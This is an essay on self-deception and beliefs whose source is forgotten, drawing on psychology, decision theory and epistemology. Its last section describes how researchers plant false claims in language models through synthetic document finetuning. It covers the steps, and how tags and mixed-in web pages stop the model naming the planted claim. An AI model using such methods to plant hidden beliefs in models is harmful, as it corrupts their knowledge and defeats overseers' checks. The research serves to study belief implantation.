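For comparison, the researchers read 54 made-up facts to 24 students and tested half the students after twenty minutes and the other half after a week. The students tested after a week recalled about as many of the facts as the patients did. The last three columns below show how each group explained knowing the facts it recalled.

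| Group | Facts recalled | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Neither experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, after seconds or minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, after 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, after a week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had learned this from a newspaper article. The patients invented a source like this in 30% of their cases of source amnesia. In the rest, they thought they had guessed or had worked out the answer from what they knew about the person.

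After a week, the students often could not say which of the two women had told them a fact, but they nearly always knew that one of them had. Seven of the twelve knew this for every fact they recalled. This kind of forgetting is less useful to a planter, who might forget which evening she forged the diary but would still know that she had forged it. Schacter and colleagues accept that months or years might produce more source amnesia. Few people remember who first told them that George Washington was the first president of the United States. But people hear that fact many times and have no reason to remember any one occasion, whereas someone who forges a diary to escape an investigation is likely to remember the evening she did it.

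The experiment also measured recall, not belief. A patient who thinks he is guessing when he says that Bob Hope's father was a fireman may not believe it. If the later believer lost the source in this way, she could give the answer but would not have much confidence in it.

The patients ranged from one who showed source amnesia for 6% of the facts recalled to one who showed it for all of them. Those who did badly on tests sensitive to frontal lobe damage tended to show more source amnesia, though they did not reliably recall fewer facts. Four further patients who had the frontal signs without severe memory loss showed no source amnesia, so it seems to require both. The researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the data, and with eight patients it is only a suggestion. But it fits the idea that people can forget an episode and still remember what they learned in it. Schacter, Kaszniak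 and colleagues (1994) report that older adults also have trouble remembering sources, and raise the possibility that ageing disrupts source memory in particular. Such a loss would have helped Sammy, the mathematician who expected to develop Alzheimer's disease, although the disease would threaten his new beliefs too.

### Messages that gain force after their source fades

None of the patients had a reason to distrust the experimenters, so remembering them would not have changed what the patients believed. A planter's case is different because remembering the source would make her reject the claim. Psychologists have studied this situation since the Second World War, when Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. They measured opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was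 larger at nine weeks. They called this delayed increase a sleeper effect. Their explanation was that people at first discount a message because of its source, and later remember the message but forget why they discounted it.

In the usual experiment, participants receive a persuasive message with a "discounting cue", such as the information that its author is untrustworthy, and report their opinions immediately and again some time later. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, distinguish two results that researchers have called a sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, participants become more persuaded over time, while people who never received the message change less. In a relative sleeper effect, participants' agreement may decline, but less than that of people who heard the message from a trustworthy source. Only the absolute effect is much help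 to someone trying to plant a belief, since she needs somebody to end up believing what they did not believe before.

A 1951 test by Hovland and Walter Weiss cast doubt on the explanation from forgetting. Participants could still name the untrustworthy sources later, even though those sources no longer made the messages less persuasive. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that the source had become dissociated from the message. Participants could recall it if asked, but it did not come to mind when they thought about the topic. Their position is very close to that of the woman who knows her watch is fast but doesn't connect this with the time she reads off it. Researchers may never be able to separate the two explanations completely because, as Kumkale and Albarracín note, they cannot conclusively show whether someone has lost a memory or merely cannot retrieve it.

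The effect was also hard to reproduce. In 1973 two reviewers judged it so unreliable that they advised researchers to accept that it did not exist. Kumkale and Albarracín combined the available studies statistically to find out when it occurs. People who received a discounting cue became more persuaded over time if both the arguments and the cue had made a strong initial impression. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and also when the cue came after the message. Anthony Pratkanis and his colleagues had earlier run 17 experiments in which the effect appeared mostly when participants learned about the bad source last.

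These conditions are hard to meet in self-deception. A planter knows that her evidence is bad before she begins, like a reader who is warned before seeing the message. If Pratkanis is right that what people learn first lasts longer, she should remember the trick for a relatively long time. She can avoid this problem if, like the official, she forgets everything about the trick before she consults the evidence, but that requires complete forgetting rather than a sleeper effect. She also needs good arguments, because forgetting the source of a weak message doesn't make the message stronger. A Credamite similarly needs some real evidence for whatever he wills himself to believe.

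People can remember a claim but forget even an explicit label saying it is false. In 2005, Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon, Denise Park and Norbert Schwarz showed younger and older adults claims labelled true or false, some of them repeatedly. Repeating the "false" label helped the older adults in the short term, but after three days it made them more likely to remember the claim as true. The researchers proposed that repetition made the claims more familiar, and that the older adults took this familiarity as a sign of truth once they had forgotten the context. Later experiments have often failed to find that repeated corrections backfire, so the reversal may not be reliable. The more modest finding that people can remember a claim without its label still raises the question of whether language models trained on documents labelled false also retain the claims without the labels.

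### Test-takers with an answer key

Zoe Chance and her colleagues have come closest to watching self-deception develop over time in a laboratory. National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* describes their 2011 study, in which 76 students took a maths test, half of them with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. All then predicted their scores on a longer test, which they knew would have no answer key. Those who had seen the answers predicted 81% on average, and the others 72%. When they took such a test, neither group did better than the other. In another version, the researchers offered students up to $20, depending partly on the accuracy of their predictions. Those who had seen the answers still predicted too high, which cost them money.

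Other groups have found the same pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, asked 47 Chinese students to judge which half of a rectangle contained more dots, and gave some of them hints on the first ten pictures. For a second test of fifty pictures without hints, the students who had received hints predicted 33.8 correct answers and got 19.9. The other students were also overconfident, but less so, predicting 27.0 and getting 20.7. Dolan (2025), in *We cheat ourselves to feel smarter and healthier, study finds*, reports an experiment by the marketing researcher Sara Loughran Dommer with 204 people recruited online. She highlighted the answers to an intelligence test for one group, and 43% of that group got a perfect score, compared with nobody in the other group. The first group again expected to do better on a later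 test without answers. Dommer points out that she can't tell which individuals cheated, because she can only compare averages.

In 2015 Chance's group asked how long such a belief lasts. They gave 71 people four short general-knowledge tests in a row, with an answer key for half of them on the first test only. That half predicted too high a score on the second test and, by a smaller margin, on the third. By the fourth, their predictions were no longer reliably above their scores. In a further experiment with 148 people, the researchers supplied the answer key again on the third test, and the inflated predictions came back on the fourth. (One of the authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. The other three authors all state on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who collected their data, that she was not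 involved in collecting it for either of these experiments.)

Forgetting plays no visible part in any of this. Chance's participants made their first prediction minutes after using the answer key, and they could look over the next test and see that it had no answers. Nobody checked whether they remembered the key, but it is hard to believe they had forgotten it. They seem to have misjudged how much it had raised their scores. Similarly, Mele's Don had the referees' comments in front of him but gave them too little weight.

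People may still be making an error about sources here. A student who glances at the right answer and immediately thinks "I knew that" has credited his own knowledge with something he got from the answer key. If that is what happens, people can get the origin of a belief wrong without any time passing, because they were never clear about it. The experiments were not designed to test this, and simple wishful thinking would produce the same predictions.

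The official's belief also becomes safer as the months go by, whereas the test-takers' belief wore off after two tests without the answers. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues gave students negative feedback after the first test, those who had seen the hints no longer predicted significantly higher scores than those who had not. The test-takers apparently did not plan to deceive themselves, either. When Chance asked 36 people to imagine having the answer key, they expected it to raise their first score but not their predictions for the next one. These experiments therefore support the deflationists more than the temporal solution, which they hardly test. A proper test would need to follow people who set out to plant a belief in themselves until they had forgotten doing so.

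### Forgetting on purpose

The amnesia drug showed that a plan to forget need not lead to a regress, but not that people can forget on purpose without drugs. Michael Anderson and Collin Green reported in 2001 that they can, to some extent. Their participants learned pairs of unrelated words. The researchers then repeatedly showed them the first word of some pairs and told them to keep the second word out of mind. The participants later recalled fewer of these second words than of those from pairs they had learned but not seen since, which suggested that refusing to retrieve the memories had weakened them.

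John Bulevich and his colleagues tried to reproduce the finding that suppression causes forgetting, and reported in 2006 that they had failed. The disagreement has since narrowed but not disappeared. Davide Stramaccia and his colleagues pooled 25 studies in 2021 and found that suppression does cause forgetting in healthy people, but that the effect is modest, and smaller still in people who are anxious or depressed. It may therefore be weaker in an official waiting for an investigation, who is probably anxious.

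Even where the technique works, it produces the wrong kind of forgetting for a planter, who needs to keep the content of a belief and forget the occasion on which she acquired it. The participants forgot some of the words, which are the content, and presumably still remembered sitting in a laboratory trying not to think of them. An evening of forgery also has far more connections to the rest of the planter's life than one arbitrary word has to another, so she would have to suppress her memory of it in response to every cue that might recall it, including the diary itself.

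Trying too hard to forget may also make forgetting harder. Hester Trinder and Paul Salkovskis found in 1994 that people who tried over several days to suppress their unwelcome thoughts had more of them. In *The Seven Sins of Memory*, Schacter (1999) lists "persistence", or remembering things one would rather forget, among the common faults of memory. He also cites evidence that retrieving and rehearsing an experience helps determine whether people remember it later. So the official's best policy is probably to leave the memory alone and stay busy, without checking whether it has faded.

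Other people, including the official's investigators, would find it hard to tell whether she has succeeded. Schacter opens his article with President Clinton's grand jury testimony that he had been shocked at how much he had forgotten in the previous six years. The investigators asked about his reputation for an extraordinary memory because they suspected that his lapses were convenient. They may have been right, but sincere and pretended forgetting sound the same in testimony.

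### What a question can bring back

If she does leave the memory alone, it will fade quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Hermann Ebbinghaus documented this pattern of forgetting in 1885 by testing himself on nonsense syllables. The official may lose most of the detail in the early weeks, but the rest may last much longer, so a second year of waiting would probably help her less than the first.

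What she has forgotten may not be gone either. Schacter thinks people probably lose some information over time, and that memories nobody retrieves may slowly fade. But he has no doubt that much forgetting is a failure to find something that is still there, and cues can bring back experiences that seemed lost. An investigator's questions contain many such cues. She might hear the date of the forgery, the name of a colleague who telephoned that evening or a phrase from one of the false entries, and remember what she did.

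The questions could also mislead her, since leading questions can implant memories of things that never happened. If she pictures herself forging the diary while an investigator is suggesting that she did, she has to work out whether she is remembering or imagining. Her belief in her innocence will incline her towards imagining, so she might keep the belief. But a person who plants a belief in herself should expect to forget its source only partly and over months, with little power to speed up the forgetting and some risk that the right question will bring the source back.

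## How far to trust a belief whose origin is forgotten

Suppose that by the second year no question can bring back the official's memory of the forgery. She may still know that she is prone to this kind of self-deception. Perhaps she remembers altering an expense report years ago and noticing months later that she believed the altered version. She can then reason that if she had been involved in the wrongdoing, she would have falsified her diary to hide it, and would have forgotten doing so by now.

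This doubt brings back the dynamic paradox in a weaker form. The temporal solution makes her forget one plan, but she can still remember her habits, and that is enough to raise the doubt. The Credamites had the same doubt about the beliefs they willed themselves to hold, but could ignore it because they willed beliefs so rarely. Someone who often planted beliefs in herself would have more reason to worry.

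### A later self who allows for her own forgetting

The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), treat self-deception as a game between a person's earlier and later selves. With probability 1 − q, the earlier self receives bad news about her abilities. She can influence the probability λ that she will later remember it, for instance by avoiding reminders, throwing away records or drinking. She can lose memories but cannot invent them. The later self has to decide whether to attempt something difficult. She tends to give up too easily because she gives too much weight to immediate effort, so the earlier self has a reason to keep her confident.

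Bénabou and Tirole assume that the later self knows about this motive, even though she cannot recall acting on it. They call this assumption "metacognition". When she remembers no bad news, she has to ask whether there was none or whether she has lost it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the probability r that there really was none:

r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

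If she always remembers bad news, r is 1 and she can trust her memory completely. If she always forgets it, r equals q, her belief before any news. She then cannot enjoy good news either, because she would remember no bad news whether or not she had received any. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a ruler whose entourage never dares to bring him bad news.

An example with invented figures shows how a person's trust in her memory and her habit of forgetting affect each other. Suppose a project will succeed with probability 0.8 if there was no bad news and 0.4 if there was. Success is worth 1, and the effort required, measured on the same scale, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After bad news, the earlier self thinks the project worth attempting if the effort is below 0.4. The later self counts future benefits at only 80% of their value, so if she remembers the bad news, she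 will go ahead only if the effort is below 0.32. If she instead believed that her chance of success was 0.5, her limit would be exactly 0.4. A higher estimate would lead her to attempt some projects that even the earlier self thinks aren't worth the effort. Forgetting the bad news is worthwhile only if it leaves her estimate below 0.6.

Now let q be 0.3. If she normally remembers bad news, she will infer from its absence that her chance is 0.8. Forgetting would make her far too confident, so she has a reason to stay honest. If she normally forgets bad news, she learns nothing from its absence and estimates her chance at 0.52. Forgetting is then fairly safe, so she has a reason to continue. Each habit sustains itself, and the same person could be stuck in either. Bénabou and Tirole find that this happens at intermediate levels of impatience, where there is also a third pattern in which she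 forgets bad news only some of the time. They also show that when costs are spread evenly, as here, the forgetful habit leaves her worse off than honesty. It makes her somewhat more willing to act after bad news, but she loses more by being unable to believe good news.

A person who allows for her own forgetfulness can still deceive herself. Suppose everyone in a large population forgets bad news and knows they have this habit. The 70% who received bad news think their chance of success is 0.52 when it is 0.4, and the other 30% also think it is 0.52 when it is 0.8. Most people are overconfident even though they all reason correctly from what they remember, because Bayes' rule requires only that the errors cancel out on average. So knowing that she tends to forget bad news reduces what a person gains by forgetting it, but may not eliminate the gain. The dynamic paradox rests on the assumption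 that knowing about a plan defeats it, which seems too strong when she knows only her general policy.

The official in the original story has less self-knowledge than this, since she reads the diary without asking whether she might have forged it. Bénabou and Tirole report that their main results still hold for people who are only partly aware of their tendency to forget, as long as they are not too naive. For someone completely naive, self-deception would be very easy.

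They also have to explain why the later self doesn't remember trying to forget. In the basic model, when she forgets the bad news, she also forgets everything that would reveal it with certainty. A note gives a more realistic case, in which she may remember drinking a lot of wine one evening but not how much of it she drank for pleasure rather than to forget. Her memory of the evening is then weak evidence that she wanted to forget something.

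### The chance that a belief was planted

The same reasoning applies to planted beliefs. Suppose a person holds 1,000 beliefs on some subject, including 100 false ones that she planted. She remembers planting 90 of them and can discount those. Ten of the other 910 are also planted, so any one of the 910 has about a 1.1% chance of being planted. If she never remembers planting anything, she has to consider all 1,000, and the chance is 10%.

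In general, let π be the share of her beliefs on the subject that were planted and are false, and let λ now be the probability that she remembers planting such a belief. Two kinds of belief come with no memory of planting: the planted ones she has forgotten about, whose share is π(1 − λ), and the ones nobody planted, whose share is 1 − π. The chance that a belief belongs to the first kind is therefore

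P(planted | nothing remembered) = π(1 − λ) / (π(1 − λ) + 1 − π)

This is 1 − r in Bénabou and Tirole's formula, with π in place of their probability of bad news. When π is 0.1, it equals 0.1 if λ is 0 and about 0.011 (0.01/0.91) if λ is 0.9. The table gives the result for other values.

| Share planted (π) | She usually remembers planting (λ = 0.9) | She remembers half the time (λ = 0.5) | She never remembers (λ = 0) |
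|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% | 90% |

In the last column, searching her memory has made no difference. Having no memory of planting is evidence against it only for someone who would probably have remembered it. An adult who doesn't remember having an operation last year has excellent evidence that she didn't have one, but her not remembering any vaccinations as a baby is no evidence that she wasn't vaccinated.

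A language model with no episodic memory of its training has a λ of 0, so its report that it cannot recall anyone planting a certain belief is no evidence that nobody did. The model can still have reasons to think π is high or low, and developers can supply some by training it on documents about belief planting.

π varies between subjects because a planter needs a motive. The official had strong reasons to plant beliefs about her own conduct and none to plant beliefs about the length of the Danube. Suppose that she has 10,000 beliefs and planted 100 of them, an average of 1%. If all 100 are among the 200 beliefs she has about her own conduct at work, then π is 50% on that subject and zero everywhere else. If she applied the average to every belief, she would be much too trusting of those about her conduct and slightly too suspicious of the rest. Her memory is probably also least reliable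 about her conduct, since she will take most trouble to forget a planting where she had most reason to plant. If λ is 0.5 on that subject, the chance that she planted a belief she doesn't remember planting is 33%, against 9% if λ is 0.9.

The right response to such a figure depends on what she wants to use the belief for. A 10% chance that the belief was planted is a reason to hold it less firmly and to look for independent evidence before testifying to it under oath, but not a reason to reject it. At 50%, she should stop relying on the belief until she has other support for it.

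Someone who never remembers planting a belief cannot estimate π by counting the cases she remembers. She needs evidence from outside her memory, such as old letters or friends' recollections. Charles Darwin, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote, noticed that he forgot facts opposed to his results more easily than favourable ones, so he wrote down each unwelcome fact at once. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends and therapists can also help by remembering facts that a person has a motive to forget.

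The formula assumes that she never falsely remembers planting a belief, although an investigator's leading questions might make her do so. It also gives only the chance that a belief was planted. A belief can easily be false even if nobody planted it, or true by luck if someone did, as the atheist's would be if God exists. If half of all planted beliefs happened to be true, a 10% chance that a belief was planted would add only five percentage points to the chance that it is false.

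### Keeping a belief after losing its grounds

Hardly anyone can put a number on π. Most people have also forgotten how they came by most of their beliefs, whether or not anyone has ever planted one in them. The problem of forgotten evidence is the question of why such beliefs can still be reasonable.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that a person may keep a belief after forgetting her reasons for it. On his "coherence theory", as Feldman (1989) explains in a review, she should abandon the belief only if she positively believes that those reasons were no good. Harman opposed the "foundations theory", which requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to give up beliefs for which they have none. People generally cannot remember their justifications, and Harman thought they should not try, because they would fill their minds with information they don't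 need.

Harman's rule lets people keep their ordinary beliefs, but it also lets a planter keep the belief she planted, as long as she doesn't find out that her reasons for it were bad. Forgetting those reasons keeps her from finding out. Even if she thinks it quite likely that she planted the belief, the rule, at least as Feldman reports it, has no obvious way to take that doubt into account.

Feldman's own objection concerns a family picnic. Suppose he believes that next Sunday will be sunny, but has no evidence about the weather and no reason to think that he is generally right about such things. Feldman thinks the belief is unjustified, even though he does not believe that his reasons for it were bad. His judgment seems right, and the example is more telling because someone planning a picnic has a motive to expect sunshine.

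Feldman also argues that Harman overlooks the possibility that people who forget their original justification for a belief can have a new one. Feldman has forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. He thinks his belief is still justified, because he knows that he is usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody has corrected him when he talked about the governor. On this view, people don't need to keep records of their evidence, but they do need some present reason to trust the beliefs they have kept.

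Psychologists have found that people sometimes hold on to beliefs even after learning that the grounds were false. In the usual "debriefing" experiment, researchers give participants invented results on a test of some ability, then tell them the results were invented. Many participants still rate their ability partly in line with those results. This may seem rational if people need not keep track of their reasons, since a participant could have forgotten that her opinion came from the test. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the intuition that it is irrational, but doesn't return to the foundations theory to do so. It treats the debriefing as positive evidence that the participants' reasons were bad, so Harman's own theory requires them to give up the belief. This argument works well for someone who has just heard the debriefing, but it does not help with the official, because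 nobody has debriefed him.

### Whether forgetting a bad source improves a belief

The official's case raises a harder question: can a person who had no good reason for a belief when she acquired it become justified in holding it merely because she has forgotten how she acquired it? *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee 2001) discusses two versions of the best-known example, which comes from Alvin Goldman. In the first, Sally reads in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. A year later she still believes this but has forgotten where she read it. Nearly everyone agrees that her belief is justified. In the second, she read it in a disreputable tabloid and has forgotten that too. Goldman says her belief is not justified this time, although everything seems the same to her.

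Goldman's verdict fits his theory, process reliabilism, which says that a belief's justification depends on whether reliable processes formed and preserved it. Memory can preserve a belief's justification after the person has forgotten the evidence, but it can't justify a belief that was unjustified at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes the philosopher Alexander Jackson's summary, "garbage in, garbage out", and calls theories of this kind historical.

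Feldman and Conee are internalists, who hold that two people with exactly the same mental states are justified in exactly the same beliefs. They think Sally's belief about broccoli is justified in both versions, because she now has reasons for it besides the article. People widely report that vegetables are healthy, and Sally knows that her memory is generally accurate and that she usually chooses sensible sources. Her knowledge that the claim came from a tabloid was a defeater for it, but she has forgotten the tabloid, so her other reasons now support the belief.

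Feldman and Conee use two comparisons to defend the view that Sally's belief about broccoli is justified, although this seems to reward her for forgetting that it came from a tabloid. If she remembered the tabloid and still held the belief, she would clearly be less reasonable than she is now. They also imagine that she believes peas are healthy because she read it in the *Times*, and that she has forgotten both sources. Nothing she is aware of distinguishes the two beliefs, so it would be very odd for her to give up one and keep the other. They accept that she does not know that broccoli is healthy, because she is right only by luck, which makes this what philosophers call a Gettier case, a justified true belief that is not knowledge.

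There are other ways to judge a belief by the believer's present state. Feldman and Conee mention the vividness of a recollection and the confidence that comes with it. *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* (2024) also defends a theory based on the believer's current state, and gives "mnemonic seeming", the way a belief strikes her when she recalls it, an important role in keeping the belief. But a planted belief might well feel as vivid and certain as any other. If so, the feeling cannot help her tell them apart, though it may explain why she does not think to try.

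Historical theorists reply with cases where two people are now in the same mental state but one of them reached it through bad reasoning. In an example by Thomas Kelly, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people work through a long piece of reasoning and end up in the same mental state, but one makes a serious mistake along the way. If justification depends only on a person's present mental state, the two are equally justified, because the mistake is in the past. It is hard to believe that they are. Thomas Senor also argues that if people don't lose justification by forgetting good evidence, they should not gain it by forgetting bad evidence.

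The parity argument is weaker than it looks. People who forget good evidence often have other support for the belief, as Feldman did for his belief about the governor. Such support would also help a belief with a bad source once they had forgotten the source. Jennifer Lackey argues that forgetting evidence and forgetting defeaters can have different effects, so a judgement about one case need not apply to the other. Kelly's case is harder to answer.

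The historical view has counterexamples too. Matthew Frise imagines a demon creating Vic, a perfect mental duplicate of an ordinary man called Ric. Vic has all of Ric's stored beliefs from the start, but no past in which he could have acquired them well or badly. If Ric is justified in believing that water boils when heated, it seems that Vic is too, yet Vic has no earlier justification to inherit. The official's investigators would hardly call Vic careless for relying on what he seems to know.

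Frise raises another difficulty for the view that memory simply preserves a belief's justification. Suppose that Sally did read about broccoli in the *Times*, and now learns that a certain journalist invented his stories, but doesn't know that he wrote the one she read. Either answer about whether her belief is still justified is awkward for that view. If it is, she seems to be justified by evidence that she could now see was worthless if she remembered it. If it isn't, she has lost her justification by learning something that, as far as she can tell, has nothing to do with broccoli.

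Huemer (1999), in *The Problem of Memory Knowledge*, defends a dualist theory, on which a person needs to have had a good reason for adopting a belief and to have been reasonable in keeping it since. Sally was reasonable in keeping her belief in both versions of the story, but in the tabloid version she lacked a good reason for adopting it. Huemer rejects both simple answers, that the experience of remembering gives a belief a fresh foundation and that memory merely preserves the old one. He also denies that the justification comes from a belief that memory is reliable.

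In *The justification of memory beliefs*, McGrath similarly separates historical justification from justification to retain a belief, and complains that the debate usually conflates them. This distinction seems to remove much of the disagreement. Sally's belief has a bad history, but she would be unreasonable to drop it now, since she has no reason to treat it differently from her belief about peas. If someone who knew about the tabloid told her that the belief was badly founded, they would be right, and she should then reconsider it. Until then, it is hard to see what she should do differently.

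Feldman and Conee's defence of Sally assumes that she knows she is careful about her sources. Someone who knows that she plants beliefs in herself cannot say this about every subject. If she estimates that half her beliefs about her own conduct are planted, her memory's good general record does not strongly support any one of them. She has forgotten the particular defeater, but that estimate gives her a general one. So even a theory on which justification depends only on her present perspective may require her to doubt the belief, as long as that perspective includes what she knows about her habits.

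The official's case also differs slightly from Sally's, because Sally has kept an old belief, while the official forms a new one when she reads the diary. Reading a diary is usually a reliable way to find out about one's past, so Goldman's theory might count her belief as justified even though she forged the entries. A critic could describe her method more narrowly, as reading a diary she had falsified, which is very unreliable. Reliabilists have to say which description matters. It would be strange if planting the belief through a document instead of directly in her memory made it better justified.

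### Unknown origins and origins indifferent to truth

Every belief has a cause, and that cause counts against the belief only if it had nothing to do with whether the belief is true. "You only believe that because of how you were brought up" is not by itself a reason for doubt, since people also learn the multiplication tables that way.

Suppose someone believes a claim that the rest of her evidence makes 50% likely to be true. If she formed her opinion by a method that is right nine times out of ten, the claim is 90% likely to be true. If a hypnotist chose her opinion by tossing a coin, the fact that she believes the claim is no evidence either way, and its probability stays at 50%. Learning about the coin would be an undercutting defeater. If the hypnotist plants only falsehoods, learning that he planted this belief would be a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the claim is false.

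Suppose she has no idea where the opinion came from, but knows that 90% of her opinions on such matters come from the good method and 10% from the hypnotist's coin. The opinion is then 86% likely to be true (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), compared with 90% if she knew it came from the good method and 50% if she knew it came from the coin. If people treated every unknown origin as a bad one, they would have to give up most of what they know.

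A dubious motive also does not mean that a belief was formed without regard for the truth. Someone may carefully check a diagnosis because she is frightened, or test a theory because her career depends on it. A more useful test is whether the process would have led to a different belief if the facts had been different. The official's diary fails this test because she would have forged the same entries however deeply she was involved. The nervous traveller who reads accident statistics is harder to judge. His belief that flying is safe depended on the facts if frightening figures would have persuaded him not to fly, but not if he would have kept looking until he found comforting ones, even though the figures he found were accurate. He may not know which he would have done, and he could not find out by remembering every page he read.

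The test needs a small change for arithmetic, because it makes no sense to ask what a child would have believed if seven times eight were not 56. We can instead ask whether her teacher would have corrected her if she had said 54.

How far to trust a belief also depends on how it has been tested since it was planted. If someone made the official believe that her office was on the third floor when it was on the fourth, she would discover the mistake the next morning. When a belief guides what she does every day and keeps giving the right results, she has grounds for trusting it that don't depend on how she acquired it. Her belief that she was not involved is hardly ever tested in this way, because she can go to work for years without its falsity affecting how anything turns out.

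## What a trained model retains about where a belief came from

A language model has a λ of zero, so it can't find its planted beliefs by trying to remember the planting. It might still find them through other clues that training may have left. The official could similarly work out from a receipt or a colleague's remark that she had forged her diary, without remembering the evening she did it.

A model might retain several kinds of information about where a belief came from, and these are easily confused. It might have a memory of training as an event, a record of which document a claim came from, a trace in its weights of when it learned the claim, or general facts about itself, such as which company made it. Training might also leave marks that the model cannot use but an outside examiner can read. Much of the evidence comes from models in which researchers planted claims themselves, because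 they then know what there is to find.

### How researchers plant a claim

*Believe It or Not* describes synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, step by step. The researchers usually planted one false claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta:

1. They start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios, the description includes an invented researcher who discovered this in 2018, a study of 14 million trades that confirmed it, and a hedge fund that profited from it. Such detail also settles questions that the bare claim would leave open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for instance, a reader would want to know whether the year was still the same length.
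2. A second language model lists kinds of document in which the claim might come up, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then proposes particular documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of a few hundred words each, at a cost of about $80.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the top of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
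4. They finetune the model to predict each next word in this mixture, but leave the tag itself out of the scoring. The model learns to write about the claim after seeing the tag, and has less reason to bring it up elsewhere.

They tried this with 24 false claims of four kinds, which differ in how much the model already knows that conflicts with them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model already has against it |
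|---|---|---|
| Event after its original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Event before its data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
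| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers then measured belief depth, which is how far a model treats a planted claim like ordinary knowledge. Suppose they have taught a model that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. If the belief is deep, the model will use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. It will also keep the belief when someone challenges it, and its internal representation of the claim will resemble its representations of true claims. SDF did well on the practical tasks for every kind of claim except the egregious errors.

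The researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and the model believed the claims about equally in each case. Its belief depended more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with the description. Varied documents also worked better than paraphrases of a single text. With paraphrases, the model gave the planted answer when asked directly but used the claim much less in other contexts.

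People in the sleeper-effect experiments at first discounted a message from a source they distrusted. The model seems to have given little weight to the source even during training. If so, forgetting the source later can hardly explain why the belief lasted.

### Asking a model to name the planted claim

The researchers also tested whether finetuned models had a memory of the training. They told the models that somebody had recently trained them on false information, and asked what it might be. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone, without the tag or the web pages, could name the planted claim in some subject areas. In one exchange, the planted claim concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model answered that it was hard to say without more details, then gave ALS research, and Relyvrio in particular, as an example of where errors might occur, and also suggested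 computer chips.

The models mentioned the planted claim about as often when the researchers said the recent training had been on true information as when they said it had been on false information. They had apparently not recognised the claim as false, and mentioning it need not show even a faint memory of the lesson. Finetuning on a narrow subject makes that subject more prominent in everything a model does. Models with the Relyvrio claim, for example, could bring up the drug even when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Similarly, someone with a tune stuck in her head can guess that she heard it recently without remembering where, and she would name the same tune whether you asked her for a good one or a bad one.

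Someone who plants a belief can remove most of this clue. Mixing in ordinary web pages made the models less likely to name the claim, and adding the tag left them almost unable to name it, with little effect on how deeply they believed it. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also made the subject less prominent, but it weakened the belief.

Longer questioning recovered some of what a single question missed. The researchers had a second model, without being told the subject, talk with the finetuned one for four turns and help it work out what somebody had taught it. The pair could often identify the claim. Asking the finetuned model whether it had any surprising beliefs also worked well, apparently because the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the model had learned the claim as a surprising one. This is a trace of how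 the planter wrote, like a phrase in the forged diary that the official does not normally use, and a more careful planter could avoid it.

The model can do all this without remembering its training. It finds a belief that stands out, and the question suggests that somebody planted it. A model would need to use this method carefully, because a belief can stand out even if nobody planted it. Leading questions can make an innocent person remember committing a forgery, and they could presumably make a model conclude that one of its sound beliefs was planted.

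### Whether a model could keep its sources

Models normally don't retain the sources of what they learn because they aren't trained to. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, generated 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about several invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from the first three letters of those people's surnames. They trained an existing model on the documents with the identifiers included, then used some of the documents to teach it to answer a question and cite the identifier of the document that supported the answer. The model could then cite other documents reasonably well, even though they hadn't trained it to cite those.

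The details of the training mattered a good deal. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time, but this led the model to associate an identifier with facts from neighbouring documents. Khalifa and colleagues had to stop it from reading across document boundaries. Showing the model each document several times, with the sentences in a different order, also helped.

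They made the task easier by having each fact appear in only one document. In ordinary training, a well-known fact appears in thousands of documents, and no single one is the source. A citation is also only a label attached to a fact, so the model can give it without recalling having read the document. Retaining that label would still be enough to fail the forgetting condition, just as Sally would have reason to doubt her belief about broccoli if she knew only that it came from a tabloid.

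Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, came closer to testing whether a model can keep individual documents apart. They finetuned several older models on the diaries of invented people, each with one to eight entries, and made every entry a separate document. They then asked for all of one person's entries in order. Models that were large enough and had enough training data learned to reproduce the right number of entries. Smaller models produced a seemingly random number, omitting some entries or inventing others.

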